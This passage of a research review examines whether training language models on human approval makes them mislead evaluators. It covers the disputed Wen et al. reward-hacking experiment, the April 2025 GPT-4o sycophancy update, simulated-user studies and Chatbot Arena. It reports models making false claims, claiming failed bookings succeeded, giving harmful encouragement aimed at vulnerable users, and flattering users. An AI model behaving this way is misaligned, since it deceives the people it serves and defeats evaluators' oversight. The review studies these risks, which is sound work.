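The closest experiment is in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a Llama-3-8B model to advise shoppers. The preference data came from a larger model that played the customer and judged each conversation before learning whether the purchase had worked out. Then 200 people recruited through Prolific used either this chatbot or one trained on feedback given after the outcome. They could not see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot about them. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K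 resolution, and the chatbot trained on immediate feedback might falsely claim that a set had it.

People rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation, but 2.65 after learning whether their purchase met their requirement. Its average true utility was −0.16 on a scale where a purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0 and the cheapest suitable purchase scored 1. The other version had a true utility of 0.43, but its rating at the end of the conversation was nearly the same, at 3.69.

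This evidence, from a newer model and real people, supports the view that approval can hide a bad result. It does not show that training raised human approval, because nobody in the human study used the model from before training. In the simulated evaluations, satisfaction rose and true utility fell during training. The training signal also came from a model. Participants accepted false claims mostly because they could not check them, whereas Wen's readers had the passage in front of them.

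*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%, and misleading language became more frequent. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. However, satisfaction ratings don't measure whether a response is correct, so they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate.

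Two 2026 studies suggest that people still struggle to recognize wrong outputs, though neither compares a model before and after training. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are short statements in code that check whether a condition holds. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. The 51% of incorrect assertions they misjudged is close to the 47.9% of wrong programs that Wen's programmers accepted after the model was trained, although the tasks differ.

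*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more AI answers as correct, including some wrong ones, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Each group had only 25 people. In Wen's reading task the model always supplied an argument, so that experiment can't separate the effect of having an argument from the effect of training on it.

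Research on political persuasion gives mixed evidence on whether optimising for human reactions makes models more convincing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), choosing responses with a reward model trained for persuasion raised chat models' persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Persuasion was the goal here, so the loss of accuracy was a side effect of deliberate training, unlike the unintended sophistry that Wen and colleagues describe.

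Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found no significant gain in persuasiveness from preference training. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model first on conspiracy texts, which also stopped it refusing requests to be persuasive, and then on persuasive arguments. The last stage, preference training, used pairs of arguments in which one had moved readers more than the other. In a study with 835 participants, training on persuasive arguments increased the shift in people's political attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference training added 0.03.

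This weakens any claim that preference training always makes a model more convincing. But the model had already learned from persuasive arguments, which may have left little to gain, and the researchers used a very low learning rate for preference training. They also measured attitudes on questions such as whether to keep the penny, which have no right answer and on which people often have settled views. Wen's evaluators judged claims under a time limit, mostly without prior opinions about them, and a good argument may have more influence under those conditions.

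## The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code behind this experiment and concluded that, in the reading task, the policy's input left out most of each story and the reward model's input left out all of it. If they are right, correctness may have stayed flat because the policy had no way to improve it. The rise in approval would then be weaker evidence about ordinary training than it seems.

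Chandna and colleagues planned to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with feedback from a model, and they noticed odd results while rerunning it. They contacted the original authors in late 2024 and again in June 2025, then posted their critique on an online forum on 1 December 2025. The critique appeared again in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which had published the original paper a year earlier. ICLR's *BlogTrack 2026* (2026) lists it as a blog post, in a track separate from the main conference papers. ICLR introduces that track by describing a reproducibility crisis in machine learning.

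### What the policy and the reward model could see

The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, though the stories averaged about 5,000. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code kept less than an eighth of that limit.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each story in full and in its cut form, with the question and the two answers, and asked whether the cut form contained enough to settle "unambiguously" which answer was right. GPT-4o said no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. It was a competent judge, picking the right answer from the full story 95% and 92% of the time, respectively. But a cut story can make one answer more likely without settling which is right, so the policy probably had to guess blindly somewhat less often than these figures imply.

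The figures also give a rough ceiling on accuracy. The cut story was sufficient for 13.6% of the validation examples. A policy that answered all of those correctly and guessed between the two options on the rest would score about 57%. The starting model scored about 52%, so training could add only about five points. Clues in the wording of the questions might raise the ceiling a little, but a nearly flat result was likely from the start.

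During training, both reward models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. They could therefore reject an implausible claim but couldn't check a claim against the text.

A policy without the story can't learn to answer new questions correctly, however good its reward is. Even a policy that has the story gets little reward for using it if the reward model doesn't have it too. Since neither model had the story, training could improve almost nothing except the argument.

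When the critics reran the original training, the policy settled on either A or B and gave that letter about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. If the right answers are split evenly between A and B, a policy that always picks the same letter is right half the time, whatever the story contains.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut each problem description at 384 tokens, which affected about 30% of descriptions according to one part of the critics' post and about 35% according to another. It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit rewarded dense code, because a program that runs out of space usually fails its tests, and that the density made the code harder for people to read. That could explain why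 the trained model used fewer helper functions. They did not test the idea, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect in programming.

### The rerun

The critics reran one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. Using the original code, they reproduced the rise in training reward and the slight fall in accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

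Then they changed several things at once. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, and replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts 128,000 tokens. They had the policy reason before answering, instead of stating its answer and then arguing for it. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble the one Khan and colleagues used for their judges.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy chose A and B about equally often. A training curve in the critics' appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70% instead. Part of that rise may come from the policy learning the new format, since early in training it sometimes ran out of space before reaching an answer.

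Finally, the critics ran an ablation, a repeat of the experiment that undoes one change to measure its effect. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They also report that reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

| | Story cut for the policy, withheld from the reward model | Full story for both |
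|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Training reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stayed close to chance | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

### What the ablation isolates

The critics' best-supported finding is that lacking the story lowered the models' accuracy. It comes from comparing the two runs with Llama 3.1, which differ only in whether the models had the story.

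The two runs with a cut story differ in the base model, the prompts and the training settings, which the critics had to retune for Llama 3.1. The hacking disappeared in the Llama 3.1 run even though the story was still cut, so something about the newer model or the new prompts was enough to stop it. In their summary, the critics attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, but their own ablation doesn't show that this was the only cause.

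Chandna and colleagues did not find out whether the newer model or the better prompts removed the hacking, because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days and they could do only one at a time. They argue that either answer would count against the original result. If a newer model is enough to remove the hacking, the result may not carry over to other models. If better prompts are enough, it may not hold when the setup is made slightly more realistic. This is a good argument that the result is fragile, but it leaves the cause of the hacking unknown.

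The prompt changes were also larger than they sound. The new prompts told the policy that a fact checker would compare its quotations with the story and label each one verified or unverified. They told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations, and to give a low score when both the answer and the argument were wrong. If the labels stayed in place during the ablation, the reward model, unlike the original one, still had some evidence about which quotations the policy had invented. The ablation would then have restored only part of the original flaw, which might be why the hacking did not return.

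The critics' definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original one. Wen and colleagues predicted that the training reward would rise while correctness failed to keep up, and correctness barely changed in their own results. A policy whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays near chance fits that prediction well, but it does not count as reward hacking under the critics' definition. The dispute depends on whether people would have accepted more of such a policy's wrong answers, which no one tested.

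The same gap affects the successful run, because higher accuracy does not show whether the remaining errors became more convincing. Suppose evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70% afterwards, as in the original version of this setup. They would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 outputs before training and about 20 after, because fewer answers would be wrong. Users would be better off overall, but each remaining error would be harder to catch. The critics call hacking of the reward model an important precondition for misleading people. On their definition it isn't strictly necessary, because correctness can rise while the remaining errors become more persuasive.

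### The original authors' reply

The critics' post includes a reply from the original authors, who distinguish the flaws they deliberately built into the reward from the misleading behaviour, which they did not build in. They did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or reward deception. Every reward learned from human preferences can be hacked, and so can automatic scores such as ROUGE, which grades a summary by its overlap with a reference text. If using a hackable reward made the result intentional, the results of almost every study of reward hacking would count as intentional.

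They add that the reward model's flaws were quite different from the human evaluators' weaknesses. The policy never trained against those evaluators, yet it misled them by methods nobody had specified, namely cherry-picked evidence, persuasive arguments and code that was hard to follow.

The reply defends leaving out the story by arguing that raters with little time can't check a long text for every answer, and that a reward model without the text imitates them. Researchers who study how weaker judges can supervise stronger models have withheld the story from human judges for similar reasons. The reply defends cutting the inputs by pointing out that popular training software, including the TRLX library that Wen and colleagues used, commonly truncates text. Leading laboratories may be able to afford long inputs, but many other companies can't.

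Finally, the authors say that intention is a spectrum. They maintain that the behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line. They also think it is worth studying how details such as truncation affect deception.

Much of this is convincing as a defence of the word "unintended". The paper's comparison with earlier work classes an experiment as intended if its rewards, training data or prompts deliberately guide the model towards bad behaviour. That class includes a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, whose rewards steered a model towards known kinds of misbehaviour such as flattery. Rewarding plausible arguments about an unseen story is less directed, since it leaves the policy to find its own way of being persuasive.

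The reply is weaker on whether the setup was ordinary. It describes the work as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study its effects. The paper had presented the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and the behaviour as a product of innocuous practices. A model organism can show what a flaw does, but applying the result to standard practice also requires evidence that standard practice has the flaw. On that point, the reply offers only the general observation that truncation is common.

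The critics also say that the paper never mentions the missing information. This isn't quite right for the task-specific reward model, because a table in the appendix lists its inputs as the question, the answer options, and the policy's answer and argument, with no story. But the table also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the code gave the policy the first 482 tokens, so a careful reader would probably have taken both omissions as shorthand. The paper does not mention the cut at all, and the reason for withholding the story appears only in the reply. The critics are therefore right that readers could not have known about the missing information.

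### Is missing information realistic or a bug?

The reply's argument has some merit for the reward model, because raters often judge answers without seeing the relevant source, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analysed.

However, hurried readers still have the text. Before the model was trained, Wen's evaluators, who had the passage on the screen, accepted right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. A reward model could learn from that weak signal, and a policy with access to the story could follow it towards correct answers. A reward model without access to the story can provide much less of that signal. Verdicts from people who had three minutes with the passage would have imitated the raters described in the reply more closely.

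Khan's experiment is also an imperfect precedent, because its judges saw quotations that a program had checked, and in some conditions an opposing model argued the other side. Chandna and colleagues point out that the reward model in the disputed experiment had no such help. The policy therefore lost reward for an invented quotation only if the quotation sounded implausible.

The cut stories given to the policy are harder to defend. A developer who wants correct answers about a document would not knowingly remove nine tenths of it. As the reply suggests, this may well happen by accident, in which case the finding that it can make a model more persuasive is useful. But that is a different hazard from the one this experiment was meant to show, and a developer can find the mistake by printing one training prompt, without better raters. Context limits have also grown a great deal since Llama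 2, so there is now less reason to cut this deeply.

This problem resembles a realistic one. Users often ask models questions that the models lack the information to answer, and a good model would admit this. The reading task required the policy to choose A or B and defend its choice, so it could not earn a reward by saying that the excerpt did not cover the question. If raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, ordinary training could create the same pressure without any fault in the code. The disputed reading result is some evidence of what a model learns under that pressure, and it applies better to uses where the model lacks the facts than to uses where it has them.

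### What survives

The human evaluators had the passage, and they accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model than from the starting one. The critics' findings don't change those verdicts, which still support the premise that outputs that exploit a training reward can also convince people, including people who have more information than the reward model did. But the reading results no longer give much support to the idea that a model able to find the right answer would learn to persuade instead.

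The criticism weakens the programming results less. The policy saw the whole problem in about two thirds of cases, and its reward came from running its code, so the reward carried real information about correctness. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the full set of tests, and its correctness rose while its errors misled people much less. If that run had the same 384-token limits, the limits alone can't have produced most of the misleading code, and the reward of two simple tests must have contributed. The corresponding run in the reading task is less reassuring. Its accuracy also rose, which the paper takes as a sign that the training code worked, but with a ceiling of about 57%, accuracy could be expected to rise only slightly.

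The probe's failure to spot wrong programs also comes from this less damaged part of the work, and others still rely on that result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of post-training and citations, describes the original experiment as the closest prior result. Its researchers committed in advance to the same interpretation if their own probe failed, that detectors built for intended deception don't carry over to the unintended kind. The critique calls into question how natural the probed model was, because the 384-token limits applied to it too, but not whether the probe failed.

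### Experiments that would settle it

The critics agree that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in products optimised on user feedback. They consider the risk plausible, especially for future models and training methods. But they don't think this experiment is very informative about whether, or how strongly, ordinary training on paid raters' judgments leads models to mislead people, and they think the reported effect is probably inflated. Whether the incentive exists, what effect it has in ordinary training, and how large the reported effect is are separate questions, and each needs a different experiment.

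Researchers can test for the incentive without training a policy. They could take pairs of answers from an ordinary preference dataset, keep those in which one answer is right and the other convincingly wrong, and have experts with no time limit confirm which is which. If raters prefer the wrong answers on average, in the log-odds sense that Shapira and colleagues use, a reward model trained on their preferences will too. The result will differ between datasets and subjects. On easy questions, raters probably favour the right answer strongly enough to remove the incentive.

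Testing whether ordinary pipelines produce the behaviour that the incentive favours would require a full training run. The policy would need complete inputs, and the reward model would need to learn from paid raters working with their usual materials and time limits. Developers would stop training when they normally do. People would then judge outputs from before and after training, and researchers would compare those judgements with gold labels. A control model trained on the true answers would show how much the false positive rate rises for other reasons. If the rate on questions that both versions got wrong rose clearly more in the ordinary run than in the control, Wen and colleagues would be right about standard practice. If accuracy rose and the rate barely changed, the original experiment would have been a poor guide to standard practice, as the critics suspect. The critics' corrected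 rerun already measured accuracy for one reading setup, so having people judge its saved outputs would be an inexpensive first step.

Testing whether the effect is as large as reported would require four versions of the experiment, in which the policy gets either a cut or a full story and the reward model gets either the story or no story. All four would need the same model and prompts. Llama 2's context window is too short for an average story, so the experiment would need either a newer model throughout or only short passages. An increase of 18 to 24 points in every version would confirm the original figures. If the increase appeared only when the policy got a cut story and the reward model got none, a fault in the code would explain the reading figures.

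This would not cost much by the standards of the original study. Judging 250 answers at three minutes each takes 12.5 hours, so evaluating four trained models and two sets of starting outputs, one for each story length, would take about 75 hours, half the time used in the original human study. At the original rate of at most $3 a verdict, the evaluators would earn no more than $4,500. Computing would take longer, up to twelve days for four runs on hardware like the critics'. Doing each run three times would take up to 36 days, but would also show how much the effect varies between training runs, which neither side has measured.

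## When users are both the trainers and the judges

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge their models, but the developer of a popular chatbot can collect judgments for free from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under its answers. The developer can train the next version on those clicks, then count clicks again to decide whether that version is better.

### How users differ from paid raters

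| | Paid rater | User of a chatbot | Voter on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose question | Usually someone else's | Their own | Their own |
| What depends on the answer | Little beyond pay | Sometimes a decision about health, money or a relationship | Often nothing, since many prompts are puzzles or tests |
| Instructions | Detailed guidelines | None | Pick the better answer |
| Knows which model it is | Usually not | Yes | Not before voting |
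| What the developer gets | A ranking of several answers | A verdict on one answer | A winner out of two |

Users know what they meant to ask, which InstructGPT's raters had to guess. Users can also find out whether the advice worked, but not if they rate the answer as soon as they have read it, and nobody pays them to check it first.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that developers want user feedback because it is free, fits their commercial interest in satisfied users, and could help a model adapt to each person. They also list its problems. Users like answers that support their own views, harm may appear long after they give feedback, they can't see everything a chatbot does, and a few deliberately reward bad behaviour. Paid raters share some of these weaknesses, but they have less reason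 to favour answers that confirm a stranger's opinions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later described how the update had passed its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

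OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI gave no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point below a frank one on the primary signal and two points above it on clicks. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, so training now favours flattery even though the scores on each signal are the same.

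Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. It judges such tests by thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

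By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It then changed its release process. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would give long-term user satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

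The episode shows how an evaluation can repeat the bias of a training signal. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks helped train the model and then judge it, so an answer that won approval by flattery counted as an improvement both times. The only doubts came from the expert testers, who were a different kind of rater.

This case doesn't show that the clicks caused the sycophancy. OpenAI made several changes at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. Using user approval for both training and testing also can't be the whole reason the checks failed. The offline evaluations didn't depend on the A/B users' approval, and they missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Users did notice the problem, and their feedback after the launch helped persuade OpenAI to reverse the update.

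### Training on simulated users

A controlled experiment would change only the feedback. Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues ran something close to that, with language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They let it talk to the simulated users, trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts, and repeated the cycle. Each verdict concerned a single answer, so they couldn't train an ordinary reward model, which needs pairs, and used a method called KTO instead.

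The conversations covered four uses, and the model learned to exploit the feedback in each:

- In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- When a flight or other booking failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, since the user couldn't see the error. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
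- In political conversations, it strongly agreed with the user's opinion, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when those users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else ordinary, sensible advice.

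Overall averages would barely show this. Suppose approval among the vulnerable 2% jumps from 30% to 90% and stays the same for everyone else. Total approval rises by only 1.2 points. A developer who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before training. Mixing safety examples into training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the trained model to manipulate more subtly.

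The simulation made targeting easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had another model write the descriptions of vulnerable users so that they implied someone gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which real people rarely announce. Williams and colleagues also admit that the setting in which users try something harmful and enjoy it is unrealistic. They claim only that if some users reward harmful answers and their messages give them away, the model can learn to single them out. The GPT-4o update supports a milder version of the worry. OpenAI described flattery that was noticeable across the product and did not report any targeting.

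### Which advice people prefer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how real people react to sycophantic AI. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so 49% more often than people did.

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models did so "48% more". That could mean about 58% if the increase is relative, or about 87% if it is in percentage points. The chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, which suggests 87%. The rates leave out answers that took no explicit side, so the typical model's rate is based on 885 of the 3,027 questions.

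In another test, reported in a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster did. Models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have given about 50%. The result shows that models often miss wrongdoing that a crowd agrees on, but the advice questions are better evidence that they lean towards the user. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

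Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared reactions to agreeable and disapproving answers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Instructions made the model treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

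People rated the agreeable version's answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, depending on the experiment. After the live chat, they also trusted its competence 8% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The comparison exaggerates the choice users normally face, because the alternative was a model told to disapprove of them. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The live conflicts also had no known correct answer, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiments show that people reward agreement when they ask for advice, but not necessarily that they reward wrong advice.

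Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. These results don't support this. The gap in rated quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale for people discussing their own conflicts, and 0.64 and 0.90 for people imagining someone else's. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right.

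Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but they infer that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. A study of actual use is consistent with this. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found cases where the models had undermined users' judgment. Users had at first rated those conversations positively.

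### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, members of the public act as both trainers and judges. Visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the operators, who have gone by the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, fit the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This gives each language model a score, whereas a reward model scores each answer. Developers advertise high ranks and can also train on the data, as Wen and colleagues did for their general reward on the reading task.

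In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. They found that some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish a score for only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Developers who serve their models directly also receive every prompt sent to those models, and the researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%.

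Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score through luck or by finding a version that voters really do prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The gain from luck shrinks as votes accumulate, but the gain from finding a preferred version remains. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that corresponds to the higher-scoring version winning about 55% of votes between them. Choosing a version this way amounts to best-of-N applied to whole models, with the evaluators' votes deciding which one is chosen.

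The researchers also tested tuning to the site directly by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a fixed opponent on 500 difficult prompts from the site. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues read this as overfitting. But GPT-4o judged the comparisons in place of people, and a model can get much better at answering open-ended requests without learning more facts. The result shows that a model can win more often on Arena prompts without gaining knowledge, but it leaves open whether the new answers were better.

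The operators answered that every developer may test several versions and that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Arena said that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" with fresh votes. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* overstated the benefit by a factor of about ten because it drew scores from an assumed distribution instead of modeling votes. Singh and colleagues describe the simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. These objections deal with luck and don't address a developer who selects for what voters like.

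Willison (2025), who writes a weblog about language models, quotes a statement by LMArena's operators that Meta's Llama 4 entry on their leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators later added the publicly released version. By September 2025, LMArena's policy limited the leaderboard to generally available models.

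The operators had already tried to separate style from substance. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they corrected scores for length and formatting, and the ranking changed. A correction of this kind adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(voter prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ · (s_A − s_B))

Here s measures a feature such as length, and γ, estimated from the votes, is how much voters favour it. The scores r then reflect the preferences that this feature does not explain. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. The correction removes only the effects of features someone has thought to measure, so a plain answer of ordinary length still benefits from an invented statistic. Correcting for tone can also penalise quality because, as the operators acknowledge, better answers may tend to have a more positive tone.

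It is uncertain how often voters choose wrongly. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it sells human-labelled data and so gains if free votes look unreliable.

### The case for satisfaction

Developers can reasonably reply that they want satisfied users. OpenAI still considers feedback clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The operators of Chatbot Arena similarly argue that a model's style is part of what people prefer.

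This defence works only if the people who give feedback resemble users in general, and they may not. Chatbot Arena attracts many software developers and excludes very long prompts. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Similarly, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

Users can also be satisfied with a response because they misjudge it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the agreeable model in terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, according to the preprint. Someone who wants encouragement and gets it has no complaint, but someone who wants an impartial opinion and gets agreement is satisfied partly because they mistook the agreement for impartiality. A developer can care about that mistake without overruling anyone's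 taste.

OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users eventually discover the result, as the shoppers in *RLHS* did when their purchases turned out to be unsuitable. It helps less with personal advice, because a person who never apologised may never learn what an apology would have achieved. Repeat use is a poor measure of whether the advice helped, since people who talked to the agreeable model were more willing to come back.

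## What experts, more time and assistance change

A developer who suspects that raters are missing errors can hire more skilled raters, give the same raters more time or better sources, or help them, for example by listing possible faults in each answer. Each change removes a different limit on the raters, and researchers have mostly studied the changes separately.

### Professional judges of machine translation

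Translation researchers met this problem before chatbots were common. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to the machine's translations and to human ones. This definition favours the machine when raters miss differences in quality. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored sentences one at a time, in random order.

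Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. Some of them saw the Chinese text and chose the version that conveyed its meaning better. On single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a gap that chance could explain. On whole articles, they chose the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37%, a statistically significant difference.

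One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences, which is easy to miss when reading one sentence at a time. Professional translators needed to see the rest of the article to notice the machine's errors of meaning. They could judge style without it. When they read only the English, they preferred the human version even in single sentences, by 106 votes to 66.

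*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared how judges with different expertise ranked the same translations. Two professional translators and three language technology researchers, all with a strong command of both languages, ranked a human translation against Microsoft's and Google's machine translations, with the neighbouring sentences in view. On a common scale similar to Elo, the professionals placed the human translation 1.05 points above Microsoft's, a significant gap, while the researchers placed it 0.38 points above, which was not significant.

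The original test had another weakness besides its raters. Half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English, which probably made them simpler, and Toral's judges found no significant difference between Microsoft's system and the human translation on those sentences.

Five judges are a small sample. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger comparison with translations from a competition held by the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation. They took ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, some by humans and some by machines. Six professionals per language pair marked the errors in the passages, and the scoring deducted 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 25 for a completely garbled sentence. Separate groups of professionals and crowd workers rated the same passages from 0 to 6. The table shows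 where each group ranked two of the human translations. The German one was a deliberately heavy paraphrase of an existing translation.

| Judges | Human translation, Chinese to English | Paraphrased human translation, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's own raters | 9th of 9 | 10th of 10 |
| Crowd workers, scale of 0 to 6 | 7th of 10 | 5th of 10 |
| Professionals, scale of 0 to 6 | 2nd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |
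| Professionals, marking errors | 2nd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |

The two rows with the 0-to-6 scale come closest to isolating the effect of skill, because both groups used the same scale and could see the whole document. Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system. Crowd workers barely distinguished between the Chinese-to-English systems, scoring them all between 4.83 and 5.11, while professionals scored them between 3.89 and 4.34. Each passage had three professional ratings and one crowd rating, which makes the crowd's ranking noisier but doesn't explain why its scores were so much higher.

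The competition's ranking had a low correlation with the professionals' error scores for English to German and a negative one for Chinese to English. Much of the disagreement was about the human translation. For the eight Chinese-to-English machine systems alone, the two rankings agree on the order of 18 of the 28 pairs, compared with 14 expected by chance. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. They found that many automatic scores agreed more closely with the professionals than the competition's human raters did.

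Earlier studies had concluded that crowd workers could evaluate translations about as well as experts, but Läubli and colleagues point out that those studies used much older systems and that their "experts" were developers of translation software. Raters who could judge one generation of systems well may misjudge the next, because the remaining errors are subtler. Translation systems of that period learned from existing translations, not from raters' approval, so this history is evidence that weak evaluators misjudge good systems, but not that training on approval makes the misjudgment worse.

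### Experts and laypeople on chatbot answers

Recent comparisons on language models are smaller, and none of them follows a model through training.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares how evaluators of three levels of experience judged 70 answers by physicians and 70 by ChatGPT to questions about drug treatment. All of them preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, but they differed on how many answers contained false information:

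| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers flagged as wrong | Physicians' answers flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 46% | 6% |
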